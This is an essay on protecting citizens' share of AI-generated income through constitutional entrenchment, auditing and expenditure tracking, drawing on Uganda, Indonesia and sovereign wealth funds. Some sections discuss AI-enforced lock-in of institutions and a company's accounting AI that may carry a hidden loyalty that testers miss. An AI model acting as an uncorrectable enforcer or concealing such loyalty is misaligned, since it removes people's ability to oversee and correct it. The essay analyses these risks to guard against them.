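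Entrenching a rule also protects any mistakes and private interests its drafters wrote into it. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and made that clause unamendable until then. Delegates from slave states had insisted on the clause, and the people it harmed most had no vote. A rigid rule is harder for powerful people to undo, but later generations may also be unable to repair it.

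### How long constitutions last

Most written constitutions do not last long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. It counts a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. The average lifespan was 17 years. The paper estimates that half end within 18 years and only 19 per cent last 50. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa.

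*Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) describes Thomas Jefferson's view that the dead should not rule the living. He proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years, which is close to how long constitutions typically last.

Elkins and colleagues found that flexible constitutions last much longer than rigid ones. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. They explain that an ambitious leader can respect a limit, amend it, or replace the whole constitution, and has less reason to replace the constitution if amending it is easy. Bolivia's 1828 constitution prohibited any amendment for ten years, and the country replaced it in 1831.

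This is weaker evidence against entrenchment than it seems. Countries that are already stable may choose flexible rules. The researchers also measured whether the constitution survived, not whether its protections did. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia won amendments that let them stand for re-election, and all three constitutions count as survivors. A lawful amendment could likewise end a pensioner's payments while the constitution survives.

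Rigid limits sometimes hold. No Mexican president has served a second term under the constitution of 1917. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to the constitution's great legitimacy. They also found that constitutions lasted longer if voters or an elected convention had ratified them, but only in democracies.

### Why AI could make rules permanent

Past regimes depended on people who grew old, changed their minds or switched sides. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence could end this dependence and allow institutions to last for millions of years. The argument has three premises: an institution can preserve its goals exactly, AI systems will enforce those goals loyally, and no rival can overturn the order. The paper claims only that such lock-in is feasible and mostly leaves aside how likely it is.

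The case that an institution's goals can be preserved is strong with respect to storage. Judges today have to guess what the framers of an old constitution would have thought about drones. The founders of an AI-based institution could instead store an AI system that had learned their views in detail, keep copies on several continents, and start a fresh copy for each hard case. Error-correcting codes can keep the data intact almost indefinitely.

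Interpretation is harder, because even a perfect copy has to learn about a world its makers never saw. Suppose a rule gives citizens half the income from "machines", and a century later engineered organisms do most of the work. Fresh copies might disagree about whether the organisms count, depending on how someone explained the case to them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting many copies and briefing each one differently. They acknowledge that preventing any drift might require an institution to suppress some lines of thought.

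Loyal enforcement requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough, because a dominant institution could use AI no cleverer than a person, test it slowly, reset it often and ban faster systems. That is plausible, but loyal enforcement would then depend partly on the institution having no rivals.

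The absence of rivals is the least certain premise. For now, leading AI companies overtake one another within months. But control within a single country could become cheap. According to an estimate that Finnveden and colleagues rely on, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Using that much to watch one person round the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and would cost under $900 if the price fell a hundredfold.

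AI could also make rules harder to enforce. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of both a despotic state and an "absent" one that loses authority to companies and groups with powerful AI. Under an absent state, a citizens' payment would fail because nobody could collect the tax that funds it.

The argument is worth taking seriously even if no institution will last a million years. If nobody could remove a fund's board for fifty years, most of today's adults would die before the board could be replaced, and one government could create such a board without dominating the world.

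The same technology might also solve the commitment problem. If AI systems that no ruler could redirect collected the tax and paid the citizens, the payments would continue even when rulers had no reason to make them. But voters could not correct the system either. Finnveden and colleagues describe a middle course, an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. Someone would still have to make sure the votes were genuine.

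### How short-term power could become permanent

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that leaders whose power is secure for ten years can use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime's chance of lasting indefinitely depends on whether each period in power makes the next one safer for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 20 per cent chance of losing power in the first period and that the chance halves in each later one. It then has about a 65 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent, it would have only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten periods.

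MacAskill expects longer lives to help rulers stay in power, but the effect may be small. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that abolishing ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, though loyal machines might remove some of those reasons too.

MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" (Cold Takes, *Weak point in "most important century"*). The argument for lock-in works by removing known causes of political change, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot exclude every possible source of drift. Nobody has observed an institution run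 by AI, so we can learn little from the record of human constitutions about how long one would last. The possibility of lock-in is still a good reason not to give AI systems enforcement powers that people cannot take back.

### When citizens can enforce a rule themselves

No outside power enforces a constitution, and judges have no army. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that constitutional limits hold when citizens agree on what counts as a breach and expect one another to resist it. A ruler who foresees this resistance will not attempt a breach, so no outside enforcer is needed. Elkins and colleagues agree, but think elites are more likely than ordinary citizens to resist.

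A simple example shows what each citizen has to consider. Suppose a government stops payments to two regions, and a protest can succeed only if both join. Each region has lost *L*, and protesting costs it *c*. Let *p* be the chance that the other region joins, and *s* the chance that a joint protest works. Protesting is worthwhile if

p × s × L > c

If *L* is 300, *c* is 100 and a joint protest works nine times out of ten, a region should protest if it sees at least a 37 per cent chance that the other will. If a joint protest works only three times in ten, the expected gain is at most 90, so neither region should protest even if it is certain of the other's support.

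A clear written rule raises *p*. If every adult is due the same amount on the first of the month, anyone with a bank account can recognise a breach and knows that others recognise it too. If the promise were "a fair share of the benefits of AI", people would argue about whether it had been broken. The government could also stop payments to only one region and hope the other stayed quiet. The region still being paid has a selfish reason to help only if it expects to be next, and an equal-payment rule makes that danger easier to see.

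Automation lowers *s*, because strikes lose their force and the machines that carry out election results and court orders might obey only the ruler.

Designers would therefore have to create new ways for people to stop the state by refusing to cooperate. For example, automated police could lose their authority every month unless a court, the legislature and a panel of citizens chosen by lottery all renewed it. A ruler might threaten the panel's members or install software without the check. The arrangement needs to be working while human officers and engineers can still defend it.

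### Choosing among the tools

A supermajority rule lets a minority block change. In a legislature of 300 members where amendments need two thirds, 101 members can save the citizens' payment from repeal. But if the law contained a loophole that helped the first builder, the builder would also need only 101 allies to keep it, compared with 150 under simple majority rule. The law could reduce this problem by requiring two thirds to cut the public's share but only a bare majority to raise it or close a loophole. A court could decide disputes over which threshold applies.

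Unamendable clauses are stricter, but they depend on the judges who interpret them. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its democratic order. Honduras had an unamendable ban on re-electing presidents, but its supreme court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term in 2017.

If a rule has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to win a vote. In 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States, which held the government's deposits, for twenty years. The bank had powerful supporters and sought an early renewal, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832 and the charter ran out in 1836. If the charter had been permanent, Jackson would have needed Congress to repeal it. Expiry dates therefore suit the powers of a fund's board or a company's licence to run the payment system. They are dangerous for the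 payment itself, because recipients might have to win the renewal vote after losing their bargaining power.

A scheduled review makes people re-examine a rule, but the rule stays in force unless they change it. New York asks its voters every twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and in 2017 they declined by a wide margin. AI could transform an economy several times in twenty years, so some reviews should instead start after an event, such as the labour share falling below 40 per cent or one company paying a tenth of all tax.

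New institutions can also receive authority in stages. A citizens' trust might begin by only collecting dividends, gain votes on share dilution and insider deals after three clean audits, and elect directors later. Staging limits the damage from an early mistake. But each stage could help the trust's leaders gain the powers of the next, as in MacAskill's account of how regimes entrench themselves, so they should have no part in choosing the people who decide whether the trust advances.

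Payments and governance need separate rules because payment rules contain numbers, which go out of date. In 1978 Californians amended their constitution so that a home's taxable value could rise by no more than 2 per cent a year until it was sold. House prices rose much faster, so neighbours in identical houses can owe very different amounts of tax, and long-standing owners have a strong interest in keeping the limit. Rules about who votes and who audits go out of date more slowly, and people need them to correct the other rules. The table shows one way to combine the tools.

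| What the rule covers | How firmly to fix it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments to all citizens | Two thirds to weaken, a majority to strengthen | Payments continue |
| The public's percentage of machine income | The same thresholds, with regular reviews | The percentage stays |
| Tax base and rates | Ordinary law | The tax continues |
| Powers of the fund's board | Ordinary law with an expiry date | The board may only pay out income |
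| Elections, courts and independent audits | The strongest protection available | They continue |
| AI systems' authority to enforce rules | Short terms that several bodies must renew | The authority ends |

### What a lower risk of repeal is worth

If a scheme faces the same chance *r* of repeal every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − r)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of repeal | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
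|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 3.8% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Elkins and colleagues found that half of all constitutions end by age 18, and they estimate that 19 per cent last to age 50. A constant risk of 3.8 per cent a year would also end half by age 18, but it would leave only 14 per cent at 50. The figures differ because the real risk changes with age. According to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), it peaks at about age fifteen and then declines. The early years of a scheme may therefore need the most protection, although designers also discover most of their mistakes in those years.

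Cutting the yearly risk from 5 to 1 per cent more than doubles the chance of lasting twenty years and raises the expected number of yearly payments over that time from 12.2 to 18.0. If each yearly payment is worth 100, entrenchment gives citizens about 584 more.

Now suppose that the scheme may contain a design fault. Parliament can repair a flexible scheme after two years, but cannot repair the entrenched one at all during the twenty. Allowing for the chance of repeal, citizens can then expect about 16.2 more years of the fault under the entrenched scheme. Entrenchment is worthwhile only if

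chance of a fault × yearly cost of the fault < 584 / 16.2, or about 36

If there is a one in two chance of a fault that costs 40 a year, the left side is 20 and entrenchment still does more good than harm. If there is a one in five chance of a fault that costs 200 a year, the left side is 40 and entrenchment does more harm than good. A fault can cost more than the payments are worth if, for instance, it gives the first builder control of the fund's votes.

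If a slow but workable amendment procedure let parliament repair the entrenched scheme after five years, and the risk of repeal stayed at 1 per cent, citizens would live with the fault for only about three extra years, and the limit would rise from 36 to about 195. But opponents could use the same procedure to attack the scheme, which might raise the risk. Unequal thresholds help because they make repairs easier than cuts.

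### Settle now or wait?

The case for settling protections early is that the opportunity may pass. Citizens still have bargaining power, and the AI companies do not yet know which of them would lose from a rule about sharing. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, because a temporary advantage might be enough to start the process leading to it. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to stop a worse order from becoming locked in.

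MacAskill suggests that the American founders could turn out to have succeeded in influencing the very long-term future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideals. But the same founders protected the slave trade for twenty years, and a machine that faithfully enforced all their views would have preserved the illiberal ones too.

Their example also supports the case for waiting. Nobody has lived in a post-automation economy, and people alive now probably hold some views that their descendants will find appalling. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take a long time to decide what future it wants. An economic designer who followed this advice would postpone irreversible choices, such as creating a board that appoints its own successors for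 ever, building an AI enforcer that people cannot switch off, or granting permanent property rights in space. Forethought warns that if star systems prove easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep that power indefinitely.

While they wait, governments would have to keep power divided among several AI builders, independent courts and more than one security force. But competing builders may cut corners on safety, and divided governments act slowly in emergencies. Waiting also shifts power toward the owners of AI, who grow richer every year that nobody decides on the public's share. And somebody could repeal a ban on irreversible choices.

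The two sides disagree mainly about whether power would stay divided during the wait. If rivals keep catching up with the leader within months, waiting does little harm and designers can learn a great deal. If one builder could become unstoppable within two years, protections that are not working by then may never take effect. Since nobody knows which is true, designers should start by settling the protections that keep later choices open, including elections, independent audits and limits on any one office's command of AI. They should also fix the minimum percentage of machine income that goes to the public.

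Most other choices can wait, and some bans on irreversible choices would require little sacrifice today. For example, no company can yet send machines to another star system, so companies have less reason to fight a ban on permanent claims there now than they will have once they can.

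## Measuring capture and repairing a scheme

A law on who receives the income from machines can stay unchanged for decades while the money goes elsewhere. Accountants can find missing money by comparing what one office sent with what the next received. It is harder to detect that someone has taken control of the rules, because every payment may still comply with them.

### Following school grants in Uganda

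In the early 1990s Uganda's central government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil, to cover books, chalk and other costs apart from wages. The money went through district offices, which had to pass it on. Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, checked whether it arrived, using a method now called expenditure tracking. In 1996 a survey team visited 250 of the country's 8,500 or so government primary schools and collected their records for 1991 to 1995. For each school they calculated

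share arriving = grants received ÷ grants the government sent for that school

On average, schools received 13 per cent of their grant. In the yearly figures, 73 per cent of schools received less than 5 per cent of their grant, and only 10 per cent received more than half.

The method needs records from people with no reason to falsify them. The schools kept theirs for their own use and never sent them to officials. Parents paid most of the costs and wanted to see proper accounts. Treasury cheques and the districts' own books both showed that the districts had received the money, so it disappeared between the district office and the school. Reinikka and Svensson found no sign that districts had spent more on other services instead. Anecdotal evidence suggested that much of the money paid for local politics, including allowances for councillors.

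Schools in poor communities lost the most. Reinikka and Svensson explain this as a bargain in which an official gives each school just enough to prevent a protest, and poor parents are least able to find out what they are owed. An earlier World Bank analysis, based on budget figures, had concluded that the richest and poorest fifths of households benefited about equally.

A similar survey in Zambia covered two grants. Schools received most of the fixed grant that each was due, but only about a quarter of the money that district officials could hand out at their discretion. Uganda's grant also followed a fixed formula, but few parents had heard of it, so a simple rule evidently protects people only if they know about it.

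### How much did publicity help?

Uganda's government responded by publishing the monthly transfers to districts in national newspapers. Reinikka and Svensson (2005), in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, report that the average share of the grant that reached schools rose from 24 per cent in 1995 to 82 per cent in 2001, although about 30 per cent of schools still got less than two thirds. Head teachers at schools nearer to a newspaper seller knew more about the grant, and their schools' shares rose more.

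The campaign became a famous example of cheap reform, but Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, thinks it only partly deserves that reputation. In the same years the government abolished school fees, doubled the grant per pupil and stopped mixing the grant with other money for the districts. Foreign donors also insisted on audits and public notices. The average school improved by 58 percentage points, while schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than schools without.

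That comparison may understate the effect of publicity, because an official who can't tell which schools have seen the figures may decide to pay them all. Partly for this reason, Reinikka and Svensson once credited the campaign with nearly 75 per cent of the improvement. Hubbard reports that they later dropped the figure, and that Svensson had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

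Kuecken and Valfort (2015), in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, repeated the analysis and confirmed that the campaign reduced diversion. They also found that it raised enrolment, but only when they used a better measure of enrolment than the original study had, and they could not confirm that pupils learned more. *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)* reports that the effect on diversion remains after accounting for several ways free schooling could have produced the same pattern. So publicity very probably helped, but nobody knows how much of the 58 points it explains.

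Hubbard also calculates that the amount diverted fell by only about 12 per cent after inflation, because the programme had grown so much. An AI dividend fund could grow much faster. If its income rose from 100 to 1,000 and the share reaching citizens rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the amount diverted would still double, from 50 to 100. Citizens would be far better off, but anyone using the diverted money to buy influence would have twice as much to spend.

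Publicity also needs someone with the power and will to act on it. In Uganda, the central government wanted district officials to stop. Hubbard cites reports that public interest later faded, and that in some very poor communities, people who might have complained about a related grant could be bought off. EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda* describes a later project that publicised information about local politicians. The politicians carried out more development projects in response, but only in constituencies with competitive elections, and unannounced audits of schools and clinics found no improvement in services.

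### Small losses in Indonesia

Capture does not always do much harm. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) surveyed 3,998 households in 400 Indonesian villages about three existing welfare programmes. Village officials and their relatives were 3 to 8 percentage points more likely to receive benefits than other people with the same consumption. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were about 6 points less likely to receive them.

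The researchers also ran an experiment with a cash programme that was expanding into these villages. In half of them, the government chose recipients using its usual household poverty test. In the rest, a village meeting chose them, and the researchers varied whether everyone or only local leaders could attend. They found no evidence of capture under any arrangement.

Their rough estimate of the harm from capture in the existing programmes multiplies three numbers. Officials and their relatives made up 15 per cent of the population. In the worst case they were 8 points more likely to benefit, compared with an average of 42 per cent. They were also only 9 per cent richer than other people:

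0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 = 0.003

Capture therefore made the average recipient about 0.3 per cent richer. In a fuller calculation, ending capture would have improved welfare by about 0.5 per cent, while identifying poor households more accurately would have improved it by over 20 times as much. Alatas and colleagues conclude that governments should worry less about local leaders and more about competent administration.

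That is sensible advice for a programme in which village heads help find the poor. It applies less well to a company that pays for a whole country's dividend. The company's owners would be vastly richer than the recipients, not just 9 per cent richer, and might be able to change the size of the payment. An earlier version of the study, *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2013), found that the Indonesian officials gained their advantage when benefits were handed out, not when the lists of recipients were drawn up. But these were national programmes, and the officials did not write the rules.

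### Stolen benefits and stolen rules

Suppose the law entitles a school to 100 but only 20 arrives, so a tracking survey finds that 20 per cent of the entitlement reaches the school. The officials who took the other 80 then persuade parliament to lower the entitlement to 20, which they then pay in full. The next survey finds that 100 per cent arrives, though the school has no more money than before. Similarly, after Chad's parliament rewrote its oil law, an auditor applying the new law would have had no grounds to object to the abolition of the Future Generations Fund.

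An auditor finds diverted benefits by comparing payments with the rule now in force. To find out whether someone has seized the rules, she has to compare the present rule with the original one and record who drafted each change, who gained from it, and whether the losers can still reverse it. Some changes will turn out to be ordinary politics, but the original percentage is still worth publishing every year, because otherwise people may forget what they were first promised.

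She also has to examine powers that nobody has used yet. If a company can stop every citizen's payment, the accounts will show nothing unusual until it does.

### What fund scorecards measure

The best-known standard for sovereign wealth funds is the Santiago Principles of 2008, 24 voluntary principles on the funds' legal basis, institutions and investments. Members of the forum that promotes the principles assess themselves every three years, but Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025) notes that these assessments are "neither audited nor scored". Norway's fund left the forum in 2016, so membership is a poor guide to quality.

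Outsiders have tried to be stricter. Truman (2010) scored 53 funds on 33 elements, using public information, but the last update was in 2019. Global SWF, a research company, now scores 200 state-owned investors every year on 25 equally weighted yes-or-no questions, ten on governance, ten on sustainability and five on resilience. It also relies only on public information. It sends each fund a draft score, and in 2025 nine of the 14 largest sovereign funds raised their scores by discussing them with the company, at least some by sending links to further information. Global SWF takes no payment for the ratings but discloses that 45 of the 200 funds have been customers of its data service or training academy.

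Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund scored 100 per cent in 2025, up 28 points since 2020, EnterpriseAM reports. New annual reports on environmental and social matters helped raise its score. The crown prince, who also heads the government, chairs the fund. A fund can evidently get a perfect score even if citizens and their representatives can't replace the person in charge, though this doesn't prove that the Saudi fund is captured. A year later, after three of the questions had changed, Global SWF (2026) listed nine funds with perfect scores, and the Public Investment Fund was not among them.

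Disclosure is still needed to track a fund's money, but a captured fund can truthfully publish its accounts, name its directors and describe its investment policy. In 2025 the correlation between countries' average scores and Transparency International's index of perceived corruption was 0.54, so the scores account for less than a third of the variation in the index. A more useful scorecard would also record conflicts and how they ended, such as the last time a fund's overseers refused something its most powerful backer wanted. Norway's supervisory council would score well, because it successfully objected to the terms on which the central bank had hired the fund's chief executive.

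### An audit of an invented fund

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, the largest AI company owes a fifth of its yearly profit to a dividend fund. The company makes $500 billion, so it owes the fund $100 billion, or $2,000 per person. But the company decides that its data centres are worth $100 billion less than it had thought, so it reports a profit of $400 billion and pays $80 billion. The company's appointees on the fund's board direct $10 billion of that to projects to "prepare the country for AI". Citizens receive the remaining $70 billion, or $1,400 each.

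Three honest auditors could report different results. One who compares the payments the board approved with the money in people's bank accounts finds that 100 per cent arrived. One who starts from what the fund received finds that 87.5 per cent (70/80) arrived. Only an auditor who starts from the profit before the revaluation gets 70 per cent.

The missing $20 billion may have an innocent explanation, because data centres do lose value when better chips appear. If so, most of the money should come back. Suppose the company would otherwise have written off the same $100 billion over the next four years. Its costs are now $25 billion a year lower, which raises its reported profits by the same amount, so the fund should receive an extra $5 billion a year until it has recovered the $20 billion. An auditor should be suspicious if that money never appears, or if the company finds a new reason every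 year to cut its reported profit.

The $10 billion of projects might also be worthwhile, so she has to find out who was paid. If the projects spent $6 billion on computing from the same company, part of the company's contribution has returned to it as sales.

| Where to look | Loss | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the company's profit and the fund | $20 billion | The company tells its lenders that the data centres are worth more | One valuation for all purposes, with disputed sums held by a court until an independent valuer decides |
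| Between the fund and the payments | $10 billion | Projects buy from the company | No votes on spending for directors with ties to the company, and a legal limit on projects |
| Between the payments and people's accounts | None | Complaints come mainly from a few districts | Banks report what people receive directly to the auditor |

All of this could be legal, so the auditor also has to find out who could increase next year's loss. In the hypothetical fund, the company has some influence over every important power.

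| Power | Who holds it | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the rule | The finance ministry, by decree | The decree repeats the company's own draft | Only the legislature may cut the payment, after publishing the cost to each citizen |
| Appointing auditors | The fund's board | The board replaces an auditor after a critical report | An outside body appoints them for a single fixed term |
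| Stopping payments | The company, which runs the payment system | Suspensions follow protests | Only a court may order a suspension, and a second operator stands ready |
| Controlling the AI that keeps the accounts | The company | Nobody can check the accounts without the company's software | The auditor keeps separate records, and the fund can change supplier |

A fund that loses a tenth of its money but has independent auditors and courts is probably safer than one that pays out everything but leaves all four powers with one company. The first fund can recover its losses, while people who depend on the second have no protection if the company changes its mind about paying them.

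### When the company's AI keeps the accounts

Expenditure tracking worked in Uganda because the schools' records did not come from the district officials. If the company's AI values the data centres, records what the fund receives and sends out the payments, all of these records come from one system. They will agree even if they are false, so an auditor cannot verify them by comparing them with each other. Testing the AI model helps, but testers may miss a hidden loyalty.

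The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the system. Chip suppliers and electricity companies can confirm how much equipment the company runs, and citizens can say what they received. If a fraction *f* of citizens were underpaid, and she asks *n* people chosen at random, her chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent were underpaid, asking 300 people would give her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case, provided they answer accurately. A survey of that size costs little, even in a country of 50 million. But if the company had cut off 5,000 activists, or 0.01 per cent of the population, she would have only a 3 per cent chance with 300 people and would need to ask about 30,000 to reach 95 per cent. Small random checks can therefore detect widespread theft but will probably miss punishment aimed at a few people. To report such punishment, people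 need a complaints body that neither the company nor the ministry controls.

Even a trustworthy system is a danger if nobody can do the work without it. The fund could test for this once a year by paying a month's dividend with its own staff and a backup system, without the company's software. Equal payments make this test fairly easy, since it needs only a list of citizens, their bank details and one amount. If the payment depended on each household's income and needs, the fund would be much harder to run without the AI.

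### The order of repairs

The auditor has found that citizens are owed up to $30 billion, or $600 each. If the government demands the money at once, the company could respond by suspending payments. It would be safer to move the payment system and the records out of the company's control first, then appoint new auditors, and only then reopen the valuation and claim what is owed.

In Uganda, the central government could correct the districts because it was not taking the money itself. In the invented country, the ministry may rely on the company, and the company's appointees sit on the fund's board. The law could set automatic consequences so that enforcement depends less on the ministry and the board. For example, if independent auditors could not confirm the fund's income within 90 days, the disputed amount would go into an account held by a court, and the company's appointees would lose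 their votes until the dispute ended.

A hostile or careless auditor could misuse such a rule to paralyse an honest fund. A court should therefore review the auditor's finding quickly, and citizens should keep receiving last year's payment from a reserve in the meantime. If payments total $70 billion a year, a six-month reserve would need $35 billion, which the fund would have to save before any dispute began.
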